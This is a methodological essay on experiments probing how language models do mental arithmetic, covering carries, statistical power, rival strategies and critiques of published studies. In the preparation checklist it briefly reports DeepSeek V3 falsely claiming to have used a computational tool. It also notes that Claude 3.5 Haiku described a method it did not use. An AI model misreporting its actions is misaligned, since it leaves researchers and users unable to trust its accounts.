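There are several ways to define the depth at which a prediction settles. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, first tried the point where 90% of the change was complete. For most words, this fell in the last fifth of the model, so it hardly separated one word from another. They used an average depth instead, weighted by how much the prediction changes at each layer:

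D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the surprisal of the correct word after layer i (the negative logarithm of its probability), and vᵢ is the depth of the layer's midpoint on a scale from 0 to 1. In a model with four layers, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the surprisal starts at 8 and is 3, 1, 1 and 1 after the four layers, most of the change comes early and D is 0.20. If it starts at 8 and is 8, 7, 2 and 1 after the four layers, D is 0.63. Both cases end with the same probability, so the margin could not distinguish them.

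Riccio and Maturo tested this on 81,957 words from eight collections of human reading times. People read words with a high D more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D. But the improvement in prediction was small, and its average across the collections was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.37). Their two controls would also be useful in arithmetic experiments. They repeated the analysis with the layers in random order, which gave worse predictions in seven of the eight collections, and with untrained models, which showed no gain.

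The logit lens can make an answer seem to form later than it does, because an early layer may already hold the answer in a form that the final step can't decode. The tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a separate translation for each layer. Hu and colleagues got similar results with both lenses in the models where they could compare them. An answer can also seem to form earlier than it does, because the correct answer can score higher than one wrong answer in an early layer even when the model gives both almost no probability.

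Repetition also affects the measure. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that tokens after an operator or an equals sign tend to settle late. In one example, however, the answer 13 settled earlier once it had appeared in the text. Experimenters who include worked examples in the prompt should therefore check that the examples don't contain the answers to the test problems.

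### Preparing the model

Before collecting any of these measurements, the experimenter has to make sure that the model is doing mental arithmetic. The preparation goes best in this order:

1. Enforce direct answers and check that the model complies. Ask for the number only and turn reasoning off completely, since a low setting may not be enough. In Hu and Wang's experiment, the models wrote about as much on arithmetic at low effort as at high. Then look at every reply for written working and at the provider's count of reasoning tokens, which should be zero. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all bill for these tokens.
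2. Switch off calculators, code execution and web search, and confirm it in the record of tool calls. The model's own account is not reliable. In sanand0's test, DeepSeek V3 claimed to have used a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.
3. Fix the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings, and start a new conversation for each problem so that earlier answers can't serve as examples. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the likeliest token each time. Repeat some problems anyway, because identical settings can still give different answers.
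4. Record how the model's tokens divide every number in the problems and the answers, including any space before a number. Two problems that look alike on the page may differ here.
5. Run a pilot on problems that will not appear in the experiment, and choose a difficulty at which the model makes a fair number of errors but is right more often than not.

Replies that break the first rule by including written working can bias the results whether they are discarded or cut short. If a model writes out its working mainly on hard carry problems, discarding those replies removes the hardest problems and makes the carry effect look smaller. Cutting replies off after a few tokens can make the effect look larger, because a reply that begins "To add these numbers" is counted as wrong. The experimenter should report how many replies broke the rule in each condition. If the numbers differ much, it is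 better to change the prompt and start again.

### How many problems an experiment needs

The pilot matters because of the ceiling effect. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of no-carry problems right and 98.5% of carry problems. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of problems needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

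where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 0.005 and 0.015, n is about 1,550, or 3,100 problems in total. An experiment with 100 problems in each condition would expect one error in every two runs without a carry and three in every two runs with one. About 13% of such experiments would record no errors at all.

There may also be too few problems to test. Only 1,260 additions of two two-digit numbers have a carry from the units and a two-digit answer, counting 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 separately. Repeating a problem adds little, since a model that gets 36 + 59 right once will probably get it right again.

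High accuracy makes the effect of a carry harder to detect because it shrinks the difference in accuracy between problems with and without one. Suppose a carry multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor however easy the problems are. If it lowers accuracy from 70% to 60% on hard problems, about 350 problems per condition are enough to detect it. On problems where the model starts at 99.5%, the same factor would lower accuracy only to about 99.2%, and the experiment would need about 13,000 problems per condition. It would need more only because the difference is smaller, since a one-point difference takes far fewer problems to detect near 100% than near 50%. A small experiment on easy problems could easily miss a carry effect that is large on harder ones.

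Recent models have had perfect scores on some quite long calculations. In June 2026, sanand0 updated the multiplication test, which has seven problems, from 12 × 12 up to the nine-digit problem, each asked five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, although the rounded answer key makes that comparison uncertain. We can't use perfect scores to rank the three models or to tell which problems are harder for them. Even if the 35 answers were independent, a model with a true error rate of 8% would get them all right about one time in twenty.

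These scores also do not measure mental arithmetic, because the test did not rule out written working. In the earlier round, o3 Mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make the multiplication easier. Dalton's comparison of Olmo 3 with and without written reasoning is more informative about direct answers.

No single level of difficulty will suit every model. On the same 35 questions, Amazon Nova 2 Lite got only 10 right. With problems that range from easy to very hard, the experimenter can measure each model at a level where it makes enough errors, and can check whether a carry has a similar effect at neighbouring levels.

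## Turning rival strategies into predictions that differ

A difference in errors between 36 + 59 and 32 + 63 supports one strategy only if another plausible strategy predicts something else. Experimenters therefore need to work out what each strategy predicts before they choose their problems. They can do this by writing each strategy as a procedure detailed enough to follow with pencil and paper. The procedure determines how many steps each problem takes, which steps can fail and what wrong answer each failure gives.

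Groen and Parkman predicted response times from the number of steps in a strategy. With a language model, the experimenter has to predict error rates instead. If each step fails independently with probability p, the model solves an n-step problem correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, it would solve 98% of two-step problems and 82% of twenty-step problems.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) applies this idea to very long additions. It assumes that a language model goes wrong only at one kind of carry, the "close carry", and that each close carry fails with the same probability, p, regardless of what happened at the others. Using problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, the researchers chose p to match each model's overall error rate, then looked at how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. They had not used the position of the first mistake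 to choose p, so they could use it to test the assumption. The assumption fitted the results for some models.

### Three strategies for the same two sums

If a model uses column addition to solve 36 + 59, it adds 6 and 9 to get 15, keeps the 5, adds 3 and 5 to get 8, and adds the carried 1 to get 9. If it leaves out the carry, it answers 85. An answer of 105 would take a less natural mistake, such as adding the carry twice. The problem takes three additions, while 32 + 63 has no carry and takes only two. Suppose, with invented figures, that adding two digits fails 1% of the time and adding the carry fails 5% of the time. The model then gets 36 + 59 right 93% of the time and 32 + 63 right 98% of the time.

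In recall, the model retrieves an answer stored during training. This takes one step, and its chance of success depends on how often the sum appeared in the training data. A carry makes no difference unless sums with carries are rarer. Wrong answers to 36 + 59 should tend to be the answers to similar sums, such as 94 (from 36 + 58), 85 (from 36 + 49) or 105 (from 46 + 59). *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models did better on problems whose terms were more frequent in the training data. Recall would explain this, but so would a calculation that works better with familiar numbers.

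The third strategy, which Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. For 36 + 59, the model outputs the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate. Suppose the estimates are scattered around 95 with a standard deviation of 3. Estimates between 90 and 100 give the right answer. About 5% fall below 90 and give 85, and about 5% fall above 100 and give 105. Since 32 + 63 also equals 95, the model should make the same errors on it equally often.

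| | Column addition | Recall | Estimate plus last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for 36 + 59 | Three additions | One recall | An estimate, a last digit and a combination |
| Steps for 32 + 63 | Two additions | One recall | An estimate, a last digit and a combination |
| Sum with more errors | 36 + 59 | The less familiar one | Neither |
| Likely wrong answers to 36 + 59 | 85 | 85, 94, 105 and others | 85 and 105 |
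| Likely wrong answers to 32 + 63 | No typical error | 85, 94, 105 and others | 85 and 105 |

An answer of 85 is weak evidence of a forgotten carry, because all three strategies can produce it. If the model answered 105 as often as 85, or failed equally often on the two sums, that would count against column addition. Recall could also produce equal error rates if the sums were equally familiar, but it would not explain why wrong answers kept ending in 5. The experimenter needs hundreds of pairs of sums for these comparisons, and has to sort the wrong answers into those that are ten too low, ten too high, or wrong in the last digit.

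### Evidence from wrong answers

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another strategy, in which the model estimates the carry as a decimal and then rounds it down. In 36 + 59, the units sum to 15, so the exact value is 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. In 32 + 63, the exact value is 0.5 and the carry is 0. Under this strategy, the model makes a mistake when a small error pushes its estimate across a whole number. Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers by the model Qwen3-4B. Answers with a digit wrong by one were most common where the exact value was close to a whole number. A curve based on random estimation errors with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the error rates well (R² = 0.80).

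If Wen and colleagues are right, the opening pair is a bad choice. Its values, 1.5 and 0.5, are as far as possible from a whole number, so the model should hardly ever fail on either sum, and the experiment would show no carry effect. A better test is 36 + 53, where the units sum to 9 and the value is 0.9. With the same estimation errors, the model would add a carry that isn't there about 2% of the time and answer 99 instead of 89. Column addition gives no reason to expect this error. However, the rounding rule also implies that a model gets half of all two-digit sums whose units add up to exactly 10 wrong, which is hard to believe for sums this short. The rule may hold only for long additions, or the real cut-off may be slightly below the whole number.

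The rounding rule also failed to predict errors in multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, including every pair of numbers with one or two digits, and left them almost no room for written working. For two-digit multiplications by Qwen3.5-2B, the rule predicted the error rates worse than a constant rate would have.

Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, but 92.7% of those wrong digits had the correct parity (odd or even). Guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right digit's parity. A carry that is wrong by one would change the parity, so such mistakes can't explain most of these errors. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the errors, so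 it still needs a test on new problems.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed the pattern. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got more problems right than Qwen3.5-2B (60.8% against 56.4%), but only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits had the right parity (odd or even). Llama and Gemma models matched parity at chance level, perhaps because they got most problems wrong.

Bolton and colleagues also used the right baseline. In the units column, 89.8% of the wrong digits were correctly odd or even, only 10.7 points above the baseline of 79.1%. The baseline was that high because three-quarters of the products were even and the model favoured even digits.

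Bolton and colleagues also found that wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B differed from the true product by only 1.1% on average, which they link to earlier evidence that models represent approximate size. This result is less informative about strategy, because any strategy that gets most of the digits right would give similar figures. In a product of about 3,000, for example, a tens digit that is wrong by 3 changes the answer by just 1%.

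### Mimicry

Different strategies can also predict the same results for every problem in an experiment. Suppose a model combines an estimate of the sum with the last digit, but its estimates are 2 too low on average when the units digits are large. On 36 + 59 it would now answer 85 about 16% of the time and 105 only 1% of the time. On 32 + 63, where the units digits are small, it would still fail about 10% of the time. The experimenter would see more errors on the carry problem, nearly all of them 85, and would probably conclude that the model sometimes forgets to carry, even though it never carries.

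Psychologists met this problem in memory research. In Sternberg's 1966 experiment, people searched a memorised list for an item, and their response times rose in a straight line with the list's length. Sternberg concluded that people check the items one at a time. If each check takes 40 milliseconds, a list of four takes 160. But Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that people could also be checking all the items at once with limited capacity. If four simultaneous checks each run at a quarter of the speed, they also finish after 160 milliseconds. The straight line shows that capacity is limited, but not whether the checks happen one after another.

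If a model has an independent chance p of error at each of n steps, its accuracy is (1 − p)ⁿ whether it performs the steps in sequence or all at once. A drop in accuracy as numbers get longer therefore does not show that the model works through the columns in order.

Anderson (1978) made a more general argument in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions. Anderson pointed out that an experiment can only test a way of storing information together with the processes that use it, and that a change in the processes can make up for a change in the storage.

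The proof is short. Let T be one step of the original theory, and let f translate each of its internal states into the corresponding state of the rival theory. If f⁻¹ translates back, the rival theory can use the step

T* = f · T · f⁻¹

One theory can mimic another by translating its own representation into the other's, performing the other's step and translating the result back. For example, one theory might say that people store numbers as digits and add them in columns, and another that they store numbers as lengths. The second theory can reproduce every answer and mistake of the first by converting lengths to digits at each step and converting the result back. It can also reproduce the response times if the conversions are fast enough. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute about mental images "barring decisive physiological data". Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing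 theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem does not support this conclusion, because different ways of storing information can lead to qualitatively different performance.

Anderson's proof guarantees that a rival theory exists, but the rival may not be plausible. The theory that converts lengths to digits and back at every step is obviously contrived. Anderson also noted that a theory with many equivalents can still be wrong, and then all its equivalents are wrong too. Experimenters can therefore make progress by listing the plausible strategies and choosing problems for which those strategies predict different results. With some language models, they can also examine the internal states, which are a counterpart to physiological data.

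Townsend argued that better-designed experiments could distinguish many serial theories from parallel ones. In one design, people look for a target in a display where either every item is a target or none is. If they check one item at a time, they will find a target on the first check, so extra targets don't speed them up. Extra targets will usually make people faster if they check all the items at once, because they can respond as soon as the quickest check finishes. Townsend judged that such studies mostly supported parallel processing. He recommended using several methods because no single one rules out every alternative.

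### Choosing the problems

Fific (2014), in *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, sets out minimum requirements for a design of this kind. Each process needs its own factor, meaning something the experimenter can change to make that process easier or harder without affecting the others. Each factor needs at least two levels, and the design has to include every combination of levels, which is called factorial crossing. Two processes therefore require at least four conditions, and four processes require at least sixteen.

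Suppose an experimenter crosses carrying with familiarity, estimated from how often each sum appears in a large collection of text. The invented accuracies below show what four strategies might predict:

| Strategy | Familiar, no carry | Familiar, carry | Unfamiliar, no carry | Unfamiliar, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column addition | 98% | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| Recall | 99% | 99% | 85% | 85% |
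| Estimate plus last digit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall if familiar, column addition if not | 99% | 99% | 98% | 93% |

The mixed strategy in the last row would look like pure recall if the experiment used only familiar sums, and like pure column addition if it used only unfamiliar ones. The full design includes both, so it shows that the effect of a carry depends on familiarity, which statisticians call an interaction.

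Some apparent interactions result only from the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose two independent steps each succeed 80% of the time when hard and always when easy. Accuracy is 100% when neither step is hard, 80% when one is, and 64% when both are. Making the second step hard lowers accuracy by 20 points if the first is easy and by 16 if the first is hard, even though the steps do not affect each other. On a logarithmic scale, the two drops are equal.

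Problems in different conditions can also differ in ways the experimenter did not intend. Dalton crossed the length of the numbers with the length of the longest chain of carries. Accuracy generally fell as numbers got longer, but for numbers of the same length it did not fall steadily as chains got longer. Some of the specially constructed long-chain problems were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains. A model may do well on the constructed problems because they resemble each other.

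Matched pairs like 36 + 59 and 32 + 63 are the simplest way to keep other things equal. Only pairs where the model gets exactly one problem right are informative. If it fails only the carry problem in 30 of 500 pairs and only the no-carry problem in 10, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002).

However, in any such pair with a two-digit answer, the units sums differ by ten and the tens sums by one, as they do here. Swapping the units digits within a sum avoids this difference. For example, 36 + 59 and 39 + 56 have the same answer, the same carry and the same digits in each column. Column addition predicts equal accuracy on both, and so does combining an estimate with the last digit. If many such swaps consistently change accuracy, the model is probably recalling some of the answers, or handling some numbers better than others.

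Item-level regression uses all the problems instead of only those that fit into pairs. Each problem is one row of data, and the equation might be

log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × carry + b₂ × units sum + b₃ × tens sum + b₄ × log frequency

where carry is 1 or 0. Column addition implies that b₁ is negative even with the other terms in the equation. Pure recall implies that b₁ is zero and b₄ is positive. The biased estimates described above would make b₂ negative, because performance would get gradually worse as the units digits grew. Forgotten carries would instead cause a sudden drop between units sums of 9 and 10. To tell these apart, the experimenter should include many problems with units sums on either side of 10, as Klein and colleagues' high correlation between carries and units sums suggests. A separate regression for each type of wrong answer would use the errors as well.

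### A multiplication study with three rival procedures

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, used both step counts and problems that favour different procedures. They gave several families of models 10,000 multiplications as text and as images, and gave some of the models audio versions too. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so misreading was not the main cause of errors.

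Balter and colleagues measure difficulty by load, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits, and use it as a rough substitute for the number of steps. The problem 47 × 36 has four digits, all non-zero, so its load is 4 × 4 = 16. The load of 47 × 60 is 4 × 3 = 12. The number of products of non-zero digits that long multiplication needs is never more than a quarter of the load, and for 47 × 36 both are 4. Load ignores carries, but it predicted accuracy nearly as well as measures that counted them.

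Accuracy fell steeply as load rose and was often near zero above 100, the load of multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. With problems written in digits, GPT-4o fell to 50% accuracy at a load of about 53, GPT-5.4 at 69 and the larger of two Qwen3-VL models at 74. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and began to fail only at about 360, on problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. But it produced at least ten times as much output as the other models, so its score is weak evidence of its ability at mental arithmetic.

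Load can predict when models fail without showing how they multiply, because almost any procedure takes more steps on longer numbers. The problems 47 × 36 and 89 × 67 also have the same load, although Balter and colleagues use them to illustrate how a model can get one right and the other wrong.

To compare procedures, they assembled 1,000 problems on which three methods differ in cost:

- **Rounding and correcting** is cheapest for 49 × 51, which is 50² − 1.
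- **Decomposition**, which splits a number into parts, is cheapest for 47 × 60. It needs 40 × 60 and 7 × 60, or two products of non-zero digits.
- **Column multiplication** is cheapest for 87 × 96, which has no convenient shortcut.

Balter and colleagues calculated how much work each method takes from the number of digit multiplications, additions and corrections. They kept a problem only if one method took less work than the others by a fixed margin. 49 × 51 and 87 × 96 both have a load of 16, so load can't explain a difference in results between them.

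A further experiment tested which method two Qwen3-VL models preferred, without asking for an answer. Each problem was followed by the opening of an explanation, such as "Decomposition: split one factor into place-value parts". The score was the model's loss on those words, which is the average negative log probability per token, so a lower score means a more probable description. A neutral opening about solving the problem step by step was also scored for comparison.

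Decomposition had the lowest loss of the three methods in both models, with text and with images. In the smaller model with text, its loss was 0.51 below that of the neutral opening, compared with 0.44 for each of the other methods, so its words were only about 6% more probable per token than theirs. The larger model assigned the neutral opening a higher probability than any of the three methods. The losses also did not reliably indicate which method suited a problem. With text, the description with the lowest loss matched the type of problem 34.0% of the time in the smaller model and 28.5% in the larger, while a random choice among three methods would match about a third of the time.

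The main objection is that a model can assign a high probability to a description of a method without using that method to produce a direct answer. Explanations of multiplication in the training text may mention decomposition more often than other methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described column addition although it had calculated the sum differently. Balter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not "a direct readout of the model's internal algorithm", and they ran several controls that address parts of the objection.

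Balter and colleagues used several wordings of each description and repeated the test with a different style of wording. The match rates changed by less than three points, which they take as evidence that the test does not merely detect familiar phrases. But the rates were close to chance with both styles, so we can infer little from their stability.

They also compared a correct step of each method with a similar-looking incorrect one. With text, both models assigned the correct step a higher probability on every problem, so they evidently connect the descriptions with real arithmetic. But this held for all three methods, so it does not show which one the models use. Similarly, a person who can spot a mistake in long multiplication may still multiply 49 by 51 by rounding.

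In another control, Balter and colleagues trained small add-ons to the models, called adapters, on about 1,000 worked examples of each method. Across 432 comparisons per model, the adapters corrected 1 wrong answer in the smaller model and 4 in the larger, but made 113 and 117 right answers wrong, respectively. The researchers attribute much of this damage to the training format rather than to adapters disrupting a better choice of method. An adapter trained only on the style of worked examples, without any particular method, also did almost nothing but harm.

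The final test used 30 trap problems, some of which look suited to rounding but need a laborious correction. The smaller model's preference for the rounding description rose from 26.5% to 34.5% across the whole set. The preference seems to depend on how a problem looks, as it would if the model had only learned which explanations usually accompany which problems.

None of the controls examines how the models produce a direct answer. The 1,000 problems would help with that, because the methods also lead to different mistakes. The right answer to 49 × 51 is 2,499. A model that rounds and omits the correction would answer 2,500, and one that corrects in the wrong direction would answer 2,501. A model that multiplies in columns and drops the carry from 9 × 5 would answer 2,099. An answer of 2,450 would mean the model had left out 49 × 1, which could happen with either decomposition or column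 multiplication.

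## Varying the carry

In 2024, Andreas Opedal and colleagues ran psychology's carry experiment on language models with few changes. For *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, they generated 500 pairs of short word problems, each requiring one addition or subtraction, in which one person has a certain number more or fewer of something than another. The two problems in a pair had the same wording and the same answer, but one involved no carry and the other at least one (in a subtraction, a borrow). All the numbers had three digits, as in an earlier study of people by Fürst and Hitch. For example, one problem in a pair might require 352 + 146 and the other 329 + 169, which both equal 498.

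Opedal and colleagues ran 23 tests, 11 on direct answers and 12 on answers after written reasoning. After correcting for the number of tests, they found one significant difference and concluded that the models did not seem sensitive to carries. Misleading wording had a clearer effect on the same models. When a problem contained a word such as "more" but the solution was to subtract, accuracy fell significantly in 20 of 23 tests. Opedal and colleagues suggested that carrying is hard for people partly because their working memory is limited, and that models may not have this limit in the same form.

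### A closer look at the null result

The results for direct answers look less uniform than the conclusion. The p-values here are uncorrected.

| Model | Right without a carry | Right with a carry | Difference (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 64.8% | 60.0% | 4.8 | 0.009 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 72.2% | 67.2% | 5.0 | 0.030 |
| LLaMA2 7B Chat | 61.2% | 54.2% | 7.0 | 0.012 |
| LLaMA2 13B Chat | 65.6% | 59.6% | 6.0 | 0.018 |
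| Mistral 7B | 72.4% | 72.0% | 0.4 | 0.835 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78.0% | 78.6% | −0.6 | 0.802 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 95.2% | 96.2% | −1.0 | 0.380 |
| LLaMA2 70B Chat | 96.4% | 97.0% | −0.6 | 0.578 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.4% | 93.6% | 1.8 | 0.117 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 95.8% | 96.4% | −0.6 | 0.578 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.2 | 0.320 |

The four smaller LLaMA2 models all scored 5 to 7 points lower on problems with a carry. For LLaMA2 7B, the accuracies and p-value imply that it failed only the carry problem in about 55 pairs and only the no-carry problem in about 31. The four models are closely related and answered the same problems, so their results are not four separate findings.

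Opedal and colleagues corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Applied to the published p-values, it gives no significant results with a 5% limit and six with an 8% limit. In three of the six, LLaMA2 models answering directly did worse with a carry. In two of the others, models using written reasoning did better with a carry. A carry probably did affect the small LLaMA2 models' direct answers, but 500 pairs were too few to establish this.

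The larger models got about 94% or more of both kinds of problem right, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a difference between them. GPT-3.5 Turbo made two errors on problems without a carry and three on problems with a carry. Its p-value matches what we would get if only one pair had one right answer and one wrong answer, so the model must have failed both problems in two other pairs. Both problems in a pair had the same wording, which probably caused those four errors.

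Mistral 7B's result is more puzzling, because its accuracy was well below 100% and still showed no difference. By the same kind of calculation, it failed both problems in about 93 pairs, whereas independent failures would have coincided in only 39. Many of its errors must have come from something the two problems shared, such as the wording or the need to subtract. When Baeumel and colleagues gave the same model bare three-digit additions, it got 93% right. Word problems add errors unrelated to carrying, which make a carry effect harder to detect.

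### Looking one column ahead

In 2025, Baeumel and colleagues proposed more specifically that a model writing its answer digit by digit uses only the next column to the right to account for carries.

Let t be the column sum of that next column, without any incoming carry, and let m be the largest carry that could come in. When there are two numbers to add, m is 1. The model then picks the carry at random from two values, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

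⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + m) / 10⌋

For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, or 14 with a carry from the ones digits. Either sum carries 1 into the hundreds, and the model correctly starts its answer with 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, or 10 with a carry. Only the second sum carries 1, and the model wrongly starts its answer with 3 half the time. When adding two numbers, the model can determine the carry unless a column's digits sum to 9.

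To test this, Baeumel and colleagues made five sets of 100 additions and recorded how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens sum below 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Carry from the units that stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
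| Cascading carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
| No carry, tens sum of 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

The models did worst where the tens digits summed to 9, as predicted. They got the first digit wrong 20% to 29% of the time on sums like 256 + 142, which have no carry, but made one error in 300 on sums like 252 + 163, which carry into the hundreds. If the models used ordinary column addition, the sums with a carry would be harder.

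However, the models did better than the hypothesis allows. A model that ignores the units can't distinguish 246 + 155 from 256 + 142, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both. A bias towards adding or omitting the carry would raise its accuracy on one type of sum and lower it equally on the other, so the two accuracies should add up to 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 174% for Gemma-2-9B and 143% for Gemma-2-2B. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add the carry in uncertain cases, but that can't explain 94% on one type and 80% on the other. All three models must be using the units column to some extent, though unreliably.

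Wen and colleagues' proposed rule, that a model rounds down a noisy estimate of the carry, would have this effect. For 246 + 155, the tens sum of 9 and the units sum of 11 give an exact value of 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, barely enough for a carry. With random digits and their estimated noise level (a standard deviation of 0.05), the rule predicts 68% accuracy on cascading carries and 76% on sums of 9 without a carry. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The close match may be luck, since the noise estimate came from another model adding three ten-digit numbers. The rule also predicts about nine errors in 300 sums like 252 + 163, but the models made only one.

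When the models wrongly started the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, they tended to answer 391, which is close to the correct 401. When they wrongly started the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4, they tended to answer 400, which is close to the correct 398. Forgetting the carry from the units in column addition would also give 391, so that error does not distinguish the strategies. But one unwarranted carry in 256 + 142 would give 408 or 498, not 400.

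### The predicted accuracy

Baeumel and colleagues also calculated how often a model with this strategy should get the first digit right. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the sum is 9:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

This treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, ten sum to 9 and only one sums to 0. With random digits, a sum of 9 has a probability of 0.10, and the prediction becomes 1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 95%. The observed figures fall on both sides of it:

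| Model | First digit right, no example in the prompt | First digit right, one example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Baeumel and colleagues describe their prediction as an upper limit on accuracy, but Gemma-2-9B exceeds even the uncorrected limit. In the first version of their paper, they reported 97.1% and 98.0% for an older model, Gemma-7B, also well above 95%. The figure of 97.4% looks plausible partly because two errors offset each other. They treated sums of 9 as about half as common as they are, and they assumed that models fail on half of them, whereas Mistral-7B failed on only about a quarter.

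The correction also applies when adding more than two numbers. With k numbers, up to ten, the largest possible incoming carry is k − 1. The last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, so the model has to guess with probability (k − 1)/10. Its predicted accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20, or 85% for four numbers, compared with 87.8% in the paper. Baeumel and colleagues report that accuracy followed the predicted decline at first but fell further with eight or more numbers.

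### Models with longer tokens

Llama-3-8B, which outputs a three-digit answer as one token, got 99% to 100% right on all five types of sum. Baeumel and colleagues tested how far ahead it looks by using six-digit numbers, whose sums take two tokens. The last digit of the first token, the thousands digit, depends on a carry from digits the model has not yet written.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry cascaded from the tens through the hundreds. The larger Llama-3-70B got this digit right in 79% of sums without a carry, 67% of those with a direct carry from the hundreds, such as 111,721 + 111,435, and 48% of those with a cascading carry, such as 111,382 + 111,634. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models look only one column ahead too. But they did not include sums in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 without an incoming carry, so the results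 would also fit a model that simply makes more errors when a sum has more carries.

### Probes and an intervention

Baeumel and colleagues probed Mistral and Gemma-2 at the first digit of the answer. The probes decoded the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well, and the units digit with less than 24% accuracy in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, the probes could decode all three digits. In the first version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues also tested the probes on the five types of sum and found that they decoded the answer's tens digit less accurately when the tens digits being added summed to 9.

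The units digit may still influence the hundreds digit even if a probe for the units digit scores low. The units affect the correct hundreds digit only through whether they produce a carry. A probe trained to read the exact digit could miss that information, so a probe for the carry itself would have been a better test.

The published version adds an intervention on Gemma-2-9B, using sets of neurons that an earlier paper from the same group, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), had linked to particular digits of the answer. While the model worked on a sum without a carry, such as 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of the tens neurons with their activity from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens digits sum to 12. If these neurons signal the carry, the model should start its answer with 6 instead of 5. Across 200 cases, the probability of the original digit fell by an average of 49.6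 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

This is good evidence that the tens neurons help to pass a carry to the hundreds. It does not show that the model uses only the tens digits to determine the carry, because any strategy that gets 347 + 482 right has to account for that carry. A more informative intervention would change the units in a sum where the tens digits add up to 9. The result also partly conflicts with *Modular Arithmetic*, in which similar interventions suggested that carries depend on mechanisms outside the digit neurons.

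### How a plain carry contrast can mislead

If column sums of 9 are the main difficulty, comparing sums with and without a carry can wrongly suggest that carries make addition easier. Suppose an experimenter draws random pairs of three-digit numbers whose sum has three digits. The tens digits add up to 9 in 18% of the sums without a carry but in only 6% of those with one. Judging by its scores on the five types of sum, Mistral-7B would get the first digit right in about 95% of the sums without a carry and 99% of those with one.

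Pairing sums with the same answer does not remove the problem. A sum without a carry is hard whenever the answer has a 9 in the tens place, as in 352 + 146 = 498. A sum with a carry can be hard only when the answer has a 0 there, and even then the tens digits add up to 9 in only about half of cases and to 10 in the rest.

This may help explain the null result of 2024, since hard sums of 9 among the no-carry problems could have offset a real carry effect. The explanation could apply to LLaMA2, Mistral and Mixtral because they have a separate token for each digit. GPT-3.5 Turbo has tokens of up to three digits and can output the whole answer at once, so the ceiling effect is the better explanation for that model.

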